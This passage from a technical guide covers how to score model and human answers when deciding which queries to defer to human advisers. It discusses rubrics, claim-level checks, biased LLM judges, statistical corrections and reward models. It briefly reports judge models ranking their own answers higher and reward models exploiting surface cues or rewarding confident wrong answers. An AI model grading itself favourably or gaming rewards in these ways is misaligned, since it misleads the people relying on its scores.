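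A blocker fits when one bad statement makes the rest of the answer worthless. If the harm is real but the customer could still use the other parts, a large negative weight fits better, and its size depends on how much money the mistake costs. Scores can then fall below zero. Cutting them off at zero would treat harmful answers as merely useless and understate the gain from replacing them.

Another fix is to rescale so that the worst possible total is 0 and the best is 1, but this distorts the gains used to decide deferral. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) rescales this way while training a model to write rubrics, where only the spread of a rubric's scores matters. The labour rubric runs from −50 to 75, so rescaling divides by 125 instead of 75 and every gain shrinks to 60% of its size. In the five-query example, shrinkage of that size was enough to stop the system deferring B.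 A blank reply, which loses 10 points for not telling her to call for help, would score 0.32. The shrinkage also varies from query to query, because each rubric has its own balance of positive and negative points, and this can change the order of the gains.

HealthBench has several versions, and they don't always favour the same model. OpenAI has published these scores for some of its older models:

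| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | 10.8 | 82.6 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |

The Consensus version relies on validation by at least two physicians. Passing a query from GPT-4o to the small gpt-oss-20b looks like an improvement of about 11 points on the first two versions, but a loss of 6 on Consensus.

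A later version, *HealthBench Professional*, uses conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT about patient care, documentation and research. Three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated the rubrics over three phases. *InclusionMed* reports that this benchmark has 525 cases and gives a score adjusted for length. Without such an adjustment, a model can gain points by adding material, with no penalty for the extra reading time.

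The scoring method matters a lot when the more expensive answerer is a doctor. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access. In ClinConsensus, physicians' answers met 34% of the criteria, against 40% to 52% for the 11 models, although different graders marked the two groups. Dhole and Agichtein scored physicians' replies against HealthBench rubrics and got an average of 0.37. On these scales, deferring to a doctor would probably lower the average score. The models may be better at answering these questions. But the rubrics also reward covering everything, and doctors tend to write for a patient who wants to know the next step. Before using such a rubric in a deferral rule, the builder should check whether the additional items help patients.

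### Human-written and generated rubrics

Writing a rubric for every query takes a lot of expert time, so builders ask language models to do it, but simple prompts produce poor rubrics. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to pick the better of two answers on the JudgeBench test set. Without a rubric, it was right 55.6% of the time. With rubrics that GPT-4o had written from the question alone, accuracy fell to 42.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-4o saw sample answers before writing the rubric, accuracy rose to 66.8%.

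Shen and colleagues then refined the rubrics by splitting any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers met, removing duplicates and giving less weight to criteria that tend to go together. This brought accuracy to 73.3%, compared with 70.0% for the same method with equal weights. Overlap is easy to miss in human-written rubrics too. In the labour example, four of the nine positive criteria concern getting the patient to better care. They account for 37 of the 75 points, and an answer that omits this loses another 10. The physicians may have intended this, but the builder should check.

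During refinement, Shen and colleagues discard criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. This is a sensible way to catch criteria that point in the wrong direction, but it is risky for deferral. A builder who applied it to the two answerers in a cascade would be assuming the gain from deferral that the rubric is supposed to measure.

Dhole and Agichtein compared generated rubrics with physicians' own on 300 HealthBench queries. Rubrics that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote from instructions alone ranked replies only loosely as the physicians' rubrics did (rank correlation 0.43). Showing the model physicians' rubrics for similar queries raised the correlation to 0.55. The average score for the same physician-written replies changed far more, from −0.04 under the first set of generated rubrics to 0.41 under the second, compared with 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics.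 A rule with a fixed penalty per deferral could therefore make badly wrong decisions with the first set even where the ranking was right.

The newest result is better but still modest. Chen and colleagues tested rubric generators on 700 queries with expert rubrics in health, finance, law and research, scoring answers from eight models to each query. Rubrics from their largest generator ranked 61% of answer pairs in the same order as the expert rubrics, compared with 58% for GPT-5.2. The top-ranked answer was among the experts' top answers only 36% of the time for their generator and 22% for GPT-5.2. Generated rubrics seem useful as drafts, especially when the model can see expert examples, but an expert should edit them before they are used to decide which queries go to a human.

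### Scoring claim by claim

An answer can satisfy a general rubric and still contain invented facts. Claim-level scoring splits the answer into separate factual statements and checks each one. It uses two quantities:

precision p = supported claims in the answer / all claims in the answer,

coverage c = reference claims that the answer expresses / all reference claims.

Measuring precision requires evidence to check the answer against, and measuring coverage requires a list of things the answer should contain. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) took that list from human operators' past replies. They were training a customer support agent for a referral programme, in which customers earn a bonus for inviting friends.

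The operators' replies were unreliable references because an agent that imitated them would learn to state facts it could not look up. An AI checker compared 8,680 claims from 2,760 replies with the agent's knowledge base and the customer data its tools could reach. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims, and only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims. The true share of unsupported claims is probably below a quarter, since about a third of the checker's flags were mistaken on 100 test examples. About half of the unsupported claims involved customer data that was missing or incomplete on the agent's side. Operator errors were rare, affecting at most about 5% of the examples inspected in a manual review.

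Stoianov and colleagues therefore counted only verified operator claims towards coverage. They first combined the two quantities with the standard F₁ formula, 2pc/(p + c), and later used

p · (0.3 + 0.7c).

A short answer might be fully supported but cover only a quarter of the reference (p = 1, c = 0.25), while a long one might cover all of it but leave half its claims unsupported (p = 0.5, c = 1). F₁ gives them 0.40 and 0.67. The second formula gives them 0.475 and 0.50, so the answer with invented claims scores only slightly higher. The full reward adds a bonus for looking things up and multiplies the total by penalties for breaking service rules, missing the customer's need or excessive length.

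With the bonus and an earlier rule penalty held fixed, switching formulas cut the share of text answers with a flagged error from 17.2% to 12.3%. Rewarding coverage alone had produced errors in 76.7% of answers. The final agent made flagged errors in 8.6% of its answers, against 13.6% for one trained to imitate a stronger model. However, a true claim can answer the wrong question, and fewer of the final agent's responses addressed what the customer needed (71.5% against 80.4%).

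The agent was then tested live against the company's older rule-based bot, with about 17,500 conversations randomly assigned to each. The share of conversations closed without a human rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and repeat contacts within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of the agent's conversations. Because the test compared two whole systems, the improvement can't all be attributed to the reward. A smaller trial against the agent trained by imitation gives a fairer comparison. Closure rates were similar, at 84.4% for the final agent and 82.2% for the imitation agent, but critical error rates were 0.9% and 3.1%. Stoianov and colleagues also tried rewarding answers for resembling operators' replies. This version won 74.2% of the decided votes in offline comparisons with the final agent, but closed only 78.6% of live conversations.

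A builder who uses this scale to decide on deferral should also score the claims that the agent can't verify. Leaving them out makes sense in training, but they may be the reason for calling a person. Suppose a good reply contains four equally useful facts, and one of them is in a record that only operators can open. Scoring only the other three gives the agent full coverage, so the gain from deferral is zero. If all four are scored, precision is the same with or without deferral, and quality is measured as coverage, the gain is 0.25. If a full answer is worth $40, that gain is worth $10, which is more than the adviser's $8 cost.

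The ten service checks used for the rule penalty have a similar bias. Stoianov and colleagues kept only the checks that an earlier version of the agent failed significantly more often than the operators did. This is a good way to find what the agent should learn, but using these checks to measure gain would overstate how well the operators perform relative to the agent.

### When experts disagree

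It helps to check for mundane causes before treating a disagreement as a difference of opinion. Stoianov and colleagues had at least three reviewers for each answer, and in their development data 26% to 30% of the answers with any error flag had only one flag. They later examined 291 cases in which a judge model, a language model prompted to grade answers, disagreed with the human flags. In 70 of them, the reviewers had objected to currency symbols that the reviewing software had garbled. In 40, the reviewers had missed an omission. Another 67 concerned additions that the agent couldn't support but the reviewers thought harmless. The reviewers and the judge also had different evidence, since only the reviewers could open the full customer records. Better software, shared evidence and a written rule about harmless additions would have prevented many of these disputes.

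Some disagreement will remain, and how the votes are combined then affects deferral. Suppose three of five experts accept the model's answer and all five accept the adviser's. A majority vote gives both answers a score of 1, so deferring gains nothing and the model keeps the query. Scoring by the share of experts who accept gives the model 0.6 and the adviser 1, a gain worth $16. If a single objection fails an answer, the model scores 0 and the gain is worth $40.

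The share is the right choice when experts differ because customers differ, since it then estimates how many customers the answer would suit. But if two experts have noticed a drug interaction that the other three overlooked, the experts should discuss the case until they know who is right, rather than count votes. *HealthBench Professional* uses adjudication for this purpose. Dropping every disputed criterion takes less work, but it can leave only the easy ones. Across the seven models in OpenAI's comparison, scores ran from 32.0 to 59.8 on the full HealthBench and only from 82.6 to 92.8 on Consensus. With a fixed penalty per deferral, gains that small would leave most queries with the model.

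Adjudication takes up experts' expensive time, and most disputes don't need it. The builder can first work out the deferral decision under each way of combining the votes, then ask the experts to discuss only the queries where those decisions differ.

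## Score answers with a judge model and correct for its errors

Measuring the gain from deferral takes two scores per query, one for the model's answer and one for the adviser's. A test set of 5,000 queries therefore has 10,000 answers to grade, too many for most firms to give to experts. A judge model can grade them all overnight, but it makes mistakes, and some of them shift queries towards the model or towards the adviser. The builder therefore also needs people to grade a few hundred answers to estimate how large the mistakes are.

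### Setting up the judge

The judge's prompt contains the query, an answer, a reference answer or rubric, and instructions for using the scale. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, gave their judges a mathematics problem, a student's solution and a reference solution with points marked at each step, and asked them to analyse the steps before scoring. A judge given a rubric can mark the criteria one at a time or all at once. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tried both methods on nine sets of answers that people had already graded. Their main findings held with both methods, and marking all the criteria at once cost 18% to 45% less.

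The judge can also compare two answers side by side and pick the better one. Grading each answer separately suits deferral better, because subtracting two scores gives the size of the gain, while a preference gives only its sign. Comparisons also depend on the order of the answers. The usual remedy is to ask again with the order reversed and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this remedy on five older models. On ordinary questions, combining it with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences from 58% to 69.5%. On a second set, where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, reversing the order lowered agreement for all five models, by up to 11 points, because it turned correct verdicts into ties.

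A language model doesn't always give the same verdict twice. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, twice on 82 criteria, the verdicts matched on 71. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but it doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time.

Those repeated mistakes can be found only with human grades. For the check set, the builder draws queries at random and asks people to grade both the model's answer and an adviser's answer, using the judge's rubric and without knowing who wrote which. A second person should regrade some of the answers. When Mao and colleagues did this for 50 student solutions, the two graders gave the same score 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more, so vague marking rules can't explain judge errors of two points or more.

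### How the judge's errors change who answers

Take a group of similar queries on which 60% of the model's answers and 85% of the advisers' answers are acceptable. The gain from deferral is 0.25, which is worth $10, or $2 more than an adviser costs. Now let a judge mark each answer pass or fail. Its sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. If q is the true share of acceptable answers, then

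pass rate = sensitivity · q + (1 − specificity) · (1 − q)
= (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) · q.

If both rates are the same for human and model text, subtracting one pass rate from the other cancels the first term:

measured gain = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) · true gain.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 multiplies true gains by 0.7. It passes 62% of the model's answers and 79.5% of the advisers', so a true gain of 0.25 is measured as 0.175. That is below the threshold of 0.20, so the firm wrongly keeps these queries and loses $2 on each. The builder can divide measured gains by 0.7 or lower the threshold to 0.14. A centre that defers a fixed share of queries doesn't need either correction.

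The multiplier is called Youden's J, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge accepting most answers looks accurate when most are right. If 90% of answers are acceptable, a judge that accepts every answer is 90% accurate but has a J of zero.

A judge that treats the two authors differently does another kind of damage. Say that it adds δ to every score for model-written text and grades human text correctly. Then

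measured gain = true gain − δ,

and the system defers only when the true gain exceeds 0.20 + δ. With δ = 0.15, the threshold in the five-query example rises to 0.35. B's gain of 0.30 looks like 0.15 and E's gain of 0.40 looks like 0.25, so only E still goes to a person. True utility falls from $132 to $128. If the judge instead added 0.12 to human text, the threshold would drop to 0.08, C and D would also go to a person, and utility would fall to $124. Again, a constant δ does no harm when the centre defers a fixed share, but a δ that varies between queries does.

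Even a judge that is right on average will overstate the gains from the queries a system defers. The system picks queries with high measured gains, and some of those gains are high only because the judge erred upwards. Suppose that true gains across a centre's queries follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the judge's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. A system that defers whenever the measured gain exceeds 0.20 will defer 24% of queries. Their measured gain averages 0.28, but their true gain averages 0.19. That is worth less than the $8 each deferral costs, so the centre would do better to defer nothing than to use this rule.

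The remedy is to pull each measured gain towards the average before comparing it with the threshold:

best estimate = μ + k · (measured gain − μ), with k = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where μ is the average gain, τ is the standard deviation of the true gains and σ is that of the judge's errors. Here k is ½, so a measured gain of 0.28 becomes 0.19 and the query stays with the model. A measured gain now has to exceed 0.30, and only 8% do. For every 1,000 queries, this rule earns about $100 more than never deferring, while the uncorrected rule loses about $80. If the average gain is above the threshold, the correction works the other way and sends more queries to people.

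### The pull towards model-written text

The δ of 0.15 is invented, but several experiments have found that language models favour model-written text. Laurito and colleagues gave five models pairs of product descriptions, one written by a person and one by a model. The models chose the model-written description 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the data and found no clear sign that each model preferred its own writing. Across products, paper abstracts and films, the extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. A judge model from another company may therefore also favour a model's answer over a person's. The size of the effect may not carry over, because the tested models are several generations old and choosing a product differs from grading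 an answer.

Layout probably accounts for some of it. Soumik gave the five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one formatted with markdown, the code for headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o was close to the humans at 53%. On length, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models favoured padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones. An adviser who types two plain sentences to a customer would lose points with most of these judges because of the formatting.

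Position had almost no effect in Soumik's test, which used two identical answers. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used answers of different quality and measured what share of correct verdicts flipped when an irrelevant feature favoured the worse answer. Putting the worse answer first flipped 8% of correct verdicts by DeepSeek-R1 and 53% by GPT-3.5. Making the worse answer longer flipped 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74% for Auto-J, a smaller model trained specifically to judge.

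These percentages overstate the bias, since some verdicts would flip anyway. Across all 12 features, Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of 93 out of 4,504. Auto-J changed 1,149 from right to wrong and 201 from wrong to right, a net loss of 948, which is a serious bias. Zhou and colleagues reduced such biases by training judges on pairs in which the worse answer has the attractive feature.

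If the costlier answerer is a stronger model, the same model may also be the judge and grade its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The preference persisted when the judges had no rubric, and revealing the models' names reduced it by only 0.09 places.

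Żatuchin's result may differ from this one because the product descriptions all drew on the same facts, whereas in medicine a model that has learned something false about a drug may put it in its answer and then mark that answer correct. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor by asking ten models to score sets of story constraints selected from a common pool. Self-preference disappeared when authorship was hidden. The medical result therefore probably comes from familiar wording or shared errors of fact. Shared errors are worse for deferral because the judge then marks as correct the mistakes that another answerer could have corrected.

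Picking a judge from a different family than either answerer is sensible but may not be enough to avoid bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that merely behave like them.

### Grading human work

A judge may also be less accurate on human text. Mao and colleagues collected 224 solutions that high-school students wrote to 14 exam problems, and had a range of smaller language models write another 224 for the same problems. Experts and four judge models graded both sets.

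| Judge | Mean squared error, model-written | Mean squared error, students | Off by 2+ points, model-written | Off by 2+ points, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.24 | 2.96 | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1.42 | 2.67 | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 5.28 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.12 | 7.57 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four models did worse on the students' work, although DeepSeek was poor on both. Mao and colleagues report squared errors, which don't show direction, and give no average signed error. But in all four cases they print in full, Gemini gave too many points, including 11 out of 14 for a solution that the expert gave 2. Across the 64 student solutions that Gemini got wrong by two points or more, the most common cause was giving credit for work that followed a serious mistake, and the next was tolerating gaps in the argument. The errors therefore probably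 inflate human scores, which would make the gain look too large and send too many queries to people. A bias toward model-written text would have the opposite effect.

The prompt may be part of the cause. It included an instruction to reward correct reasoning even if the presentation was weak, while the experts took points off for missing steps. Students probably skip more steps than models do, so this instruction would have raised the students' scores more.

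A judge's average error can't exceed the square root of its mean squared error, which for Gemini is 1.7 points on student work. On a 14-point problem, leniency can raise the average human score by at most 0.12. Noise is a bigger problem. If Gemini's errors on the two kinds of text are independent, a measured gain has a typical error of √(2.96 + 1.24), or about 2 points. On the same 14-point problem that is 0.15, about 1.5 times the error in the bell-curve example.

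Judges aren't always lenient. In one set of essays by learners of English, used by Rao and Callison-Burch, human raters put 36.3% of the marks in the top two levels, while a group of five judges put at most 4.2% there. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) found leniency again on school science answers, with its model often marking irrelevant answers as partly correct. None of these essays or answers came from paid advisers, so a support centre has to measure whether its judge is too lenient or too harsh on its own advisers' replies.

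### Why a second judge adds little

Having a second model check the first one's verdicts works as a safeguard only if the two make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with Jev, a cheap classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation, and with three language models that cost 29 to 325 times as much. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. More expensive models, one from each of the same three companies, did hardly better, giving the same wrong verdict 94.8% of the time.

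Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of the cheaper language models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds tuned on the test data. Pooling the judges' votes was no better than using the most accurate judge. Some of Jev's "errors" may be matters of opinion, since the human raters disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 confident errors that had several raters. This weakens the claim that the judges are all wrong, but it doesn't make a second judge more useful.

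Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that a score is right. A judge with a specificity of 0.8 passes 20% of unacceptable answers. If a second judge had the same specificity but made its errors independently, only 4% would pass both. That share would be 19% if the second judge repeated 96% of the first one's errors.

### Correcting the scores

The builder's simplest correction is to hide the author by removing names, signatures and phrases such as "as an AI" before grading. Chae and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another's, whoever had produced it. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad and Rohban, 2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured answers labelled as coming from experts, followed by humans, language models and unknown sources, in that order. Visible labels would therefore favour the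 advisers while the text itself favours the model, and these biases may not cancel out. The effect of labels also varies between texts. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 higher when the label named a rival model. Hiding the author isn't enough, though, because the medical judges ranked their own answers higher even without labels.

Next, the builder can make the two answers look alike. Żatuchin cites work by Chen and colleagues in which rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. Rewriting helped much less with judges of student mathematics. Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 badly misgraded solutions in textbook style, and Gemini was still off by at least two points on 89% of them. Some improvement was likely even without rewriting, because they had picked solutions with large grading errors. The rewriter may also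 correct a mistake in an answer without anyone noticing, and the Taobao ratings suggest that style may be part of what customers want. Removing headings and bullet points from both answers is fairly safe, but more extensive rewriting needs spot checks.

The remaining bias has to come out of the numbers. Solving the pass-rate formula for q gives

true share = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

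Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, with both error rates estimated from human-graded answers. For deferral, each author needs separate rates. Return to the group of queries with shares of 0.60 and 0.85, and let the judge's specificity be 0.8 on human text but only 0.6 on model text. It now passes 79.5% of the advisers' answers and 70% of the model's, a gap of 0.095. Applying the human-text rates to both gives a gain of 0.14, and the model keeps the queries. Using each author's own rates gives

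(0.795 − 0.2) / 0.7 − (0.70 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25,

and the queries go to an adviser, as they should.

Correcting verdicts on two sources of answers with the same judge error rates can rank the sources in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Mistral Large to judge two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval far from zero. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Both sets of answers came from language models. A person's answers and a model's probably differ more, which makes a shared correction riskier.

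The human grades limit how precise any of this can be. With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.8 and a true share of 0.60, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives a margin of about ±0.07 from 200 human-graded answers, however many more the judge scores. Unfortunately, the same 200 grades with no judge at all would also give ±0.07. Fiedler gets better results from another method, PPI++:

estimate = human average on the check set + λ · (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the check set).

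Here the estimate starts from the average human grade, and the judge's scores only correct for a check set that is unusually easy or hard. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's scores track the human grades. In this example the best value is about 0.7, which reduces the margin to ±0.05, the same as doubling the number of human grades. If the judge's scores don't track the human grades at all, λ goes to zero and the estimate is the human average. In the biology comparison this method got the direction right, but its estimate of 14.9 points was three times too large. A gain combines two such estimates, so even with 200 grades for each author its margin is about ±0.07. With that margin, a measured gain of 0.25 can't show whether the true gain is above the threshold of 0.20.

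Both methods correct averages over a group of queries. For single queries, the builder can fit a straight line to the check set:

expected true gain = a + b · judge's measured gain.

The constant a corrects for a steady bias towards one author, and the slope b corrects for both the shrinkage from random error and the pull towards the average. This works only if the check set is a random sample of the queries that the rule will handle. If the bias differs between types of question, such as returns and account questions, each type needs its own line.

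### When a person should grade instead

As with disputes between experts, human grading is most useful where it could change a deferral decision, which mostly means corrected gains between roughly 0.10 and 0.30. Whether a grade is worth its price depends on all the decisions it affects. Paying $8 to settle query B alone isn't worthwhile, because keeping B by mistake costs only $4. But if B represents 500 similar queries a month, the same mistake costs $2,000 a month.

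Disagreement between repeated judgments is another useful signal. Deng and colleagues had a Qwen model grade each science answer ten times and passed the answer to a person unless enough of the runs agreed. For correct-or-incorrect grading, a stricter threshold cut the share of answers that the model graded from 98.2% to 85.6% and raised its accuracy on them from 77.4% to 81.1%. These figures imply that the model had been right on about 52% of the additional answers passed to a person, which is about chance, so passing them on was worthwhile. When there were five possible grades, the model graded only 54% of the answers under the strict threshold and still got more than a third of those wrong.

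Agreement between runs therefore doesn't guarantee that a score is correct, and neither does a judge's stated confidence. In most of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the errors Jev shared with other judges were most common among its most confident verdicts. A builder who sends only doubtful cases to people will miss those errors, so people should also grade a random sample of the confident ones. A reply that relies on a customer record the judge can't open should go straight to someone who can open it.

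## Use reward models and preference data without misreading their scale

A reward model scores answers more cheaply than a judge model. It takes a query and an answer and returns a number, the reward, with no written explanation. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person has picked the better one, and picking takes less work than marking a rubric. But a reward is not a quality score, so a builder who puts rewards straight into the deferral rule may defer the wrong queries.

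### Fitting rewards to people's choices

Most reward models, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Write R(x, a) for the reward of answer a to query x. The probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(R(x, a) − R(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average over all pairs of

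−log σ(R(x, chosen answer) − R(x, rejected answer)).

This loss depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to a query doesn't change the loss. The amount can differ from query to query. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this and concludes that the reward's zero level is arbitrary for each query.

A threshold on one answer's reward has no fixed meaning across queries, so the builder should use the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same query. Suppose the model's answer to query B gets a reward of 1.0 and the adviser's gets 2.5, while for query D the rewards are 1.5 and 2.0. A rule that defers whenever the model's answer scores below 1.2 defers B and keeps D. If both of B's rewards rise by 1, their difference is still 1.5 and they fit every recorded choice equally well, but the rule no longer defers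 B.

In practice a single neural network scores the answers to all queries, so similar queries probably get similar zero levels, and a threshold on single rewards may do better than chance. But such a threshold relies on how the network happens to generalise, because nobody compared answers to different queries. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the classic theory, which concerns players in a tournament, doesn't carry over directly to such a network. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), reward comparisons are meaningful only between answers linked by similar training comparisons.

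A live system has to predict the difference between the two rewards, because the adviser hasn't written anything yet.

### Win rate and expected quality

A reward difference is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. A difference of 2.2, for example, means odds of nine to one. These odds depend on how consistently people choose, as well as on how much better the answer is. Suppose people perceive a true gain g through noise of size s, and so prefer the adviser's answer with probability σ(g/s). The fitted reward difference is then g/s. If s is 0.05 for delivery questions and 0.25 for account questions, a reward difference of 2 means a gain of 0.10 on a delivery question and 0.50 on an account question. A gain of 0.20, the deferral threshold, corresponds to a 98% win rate for delivery questions and a 69% win rate for account questions. As *Variance-aware Reward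 Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out, the Bradley-Terry formula fixes the noise distribution, so any variation in consistency changes the fitted rewards.

When answer quality varies, win rate and gain can rank queries in opposite order. For example, advisers might answer a delivery question slightly better than the model nearly every time. On an account question, the model might often give a useless answer, which the adviser easily beats, and otherwise give a correct, well-written answer that is slightly better than the adviser's.

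| | Delivery question | Account question |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser wins | 90% | 55% |
| Reward difference | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Adviser's lead when ahead | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Adviser's deficit when behind | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Average gain | 0.05 | 0.285 |
| Value of gain minus $8 | −$6.00 | +$3.40 |

The average gain is the win rate times the lead, minus the loss rate times the deficit. For the account question, this is 0.55 × 0.60 − 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.285. Any win-rate threshold between 55% and 90% defers only the delivery question and loses $6. A lower threshold defers both and loses $2.60, while a higher one defers neither. Deferring the account question alone would earn $3.40, but no win-rate threshold does this.

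Win rates measure the gain from deferring when quality is pass or fail and the builder records ties. The gain is the share of comparisons in which only the adviser's answer is acceptable, minus the share in which only the model's is. If the adviser wins 8 comparisons in 100, loses 2 and ties 90, the gain is 0.06, or $2.40. Leaving out the ties turns the same results into an 80% win rate, which looks like a strong case for deferring.

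### Converting rewards into quality

The builder needs some absolute grades to turn rewards into gains, and the judge model's check set already has them. The builder runs the reward model on the same answers and subtracts the reward for the model's answer from the reward for the adviser's. The builder then fits a straight line as for a judge's scores, using this difference in place of the judge's measured gain. Subtracting before fitting removes the arbitrary zero. With the noise levels above, the slope would be 0.05 for delivery questions and 0.25 for account questions, so each type needs its own line. No gain can exceed 1, so with enough grades a curve that flattens at the ends is safer than a straight line.

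Fitting a single line to all queries can fail badly. A line through the two questions in the table would have a slope of about −0.12, so a larger reward difference would predict a smaller gain. A builder who finds a flat or negative slope should split the queries by type or stop using the reward for deferral.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* trains a reward model on both comparisons and labels for single answers. Each label records whether an answer meets a set standard. With two standards, such as "acceptable" and "excellent", the labels determine both the average utility of each answer and the noise around it. The proof of this assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. The firm still has to decide what meeting each standard is worth.

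Converting a reward to the right units can't make it more informative. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with a cheap model that is right 90% of the time, a strong model that is right 99% of the time, and a router that can't tell one query from another. The router predicts 90% for the cheap model on every query, which is perfectly calibrated, but it has to send 89% of queries to the strong model to reach 98% accuracy overall. Even if the strong model costs 25 times as much, routing saves only about 11% compared with using the strong model for every query.

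### When people prefer the wrong answer

A well-fitted reward model predicts what people choose, which isn't always what helps them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. In a support chat, a model that confidently gives the wrong refund date could score higher than an adviser who says she needs to check. In the trials by Stoianov and colleagues, the agent that won most of the offline votes didn't close the most live conversations.

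*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model that learns to exploit surface cues in a public preference dataset. The cues do predict which answer people chose, so more comparisons of the same kind probably wouldn't remove them. The paper proposes reweighting each training pair and retraining. To measure the problem, a builder also needs someone to grade factual correctness separately on the check set. If people often prefer wrong answers, correctness should be a blocker in the quality score, whatever the reward.

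*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes that the usual guarantees assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when choices don't follow it, the best-fitting reward depends on which answers people compared.

Suppose that 70% of customers prefer an adviser's reply to a short model reply, 70% prefer the short model reply to a long one, and 70% prefer the long one to the adviser's. If the training data contain only the first two comparisons, the fitted rewards predict that 84% prefer the adviser's reply to the long one, when only 30% do. Public preference data mostly compare models with each other, so a builder who wants to know when the model should defer to a person should collect direct comparisons between advisers and the model.

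### From Hybrid LLM to RouteJudge

Early routers relied on win rates. In *Hybrid LLM*, Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024) measured quality with the BART score, which uses an older language model to compare an answer with a reference. They sampled ten answers per query from a small model and ten from a large one, then estimated the probability that the small model scored at least as high. Their router learned to predict this probability from the query and sent queries with a high probability to the small model. Sending 40% of queries to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 instead of the 13-billion-parameter one didn't lower the average score. Sending the same share to the larger Llama 2 instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered it by 2.9%.

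These percentages are hard to interpret because BART scores are negative numbers. Ding and colleagues give five answers to a question about where an aircraft was built. Two answers with the same facts score −0.927 and −1.12, a difference of 21%. An answer that leaves out the city scores 0.51 lower than the second of these, and one that also leaves out the manufacturer scores 0.62 lower still. An answer that calls the aircraft fictional scores only 0.68 below that. The score ranks the answers sensibly, but a firm would probably pay far more to avoid the false answer than an incomplete one.

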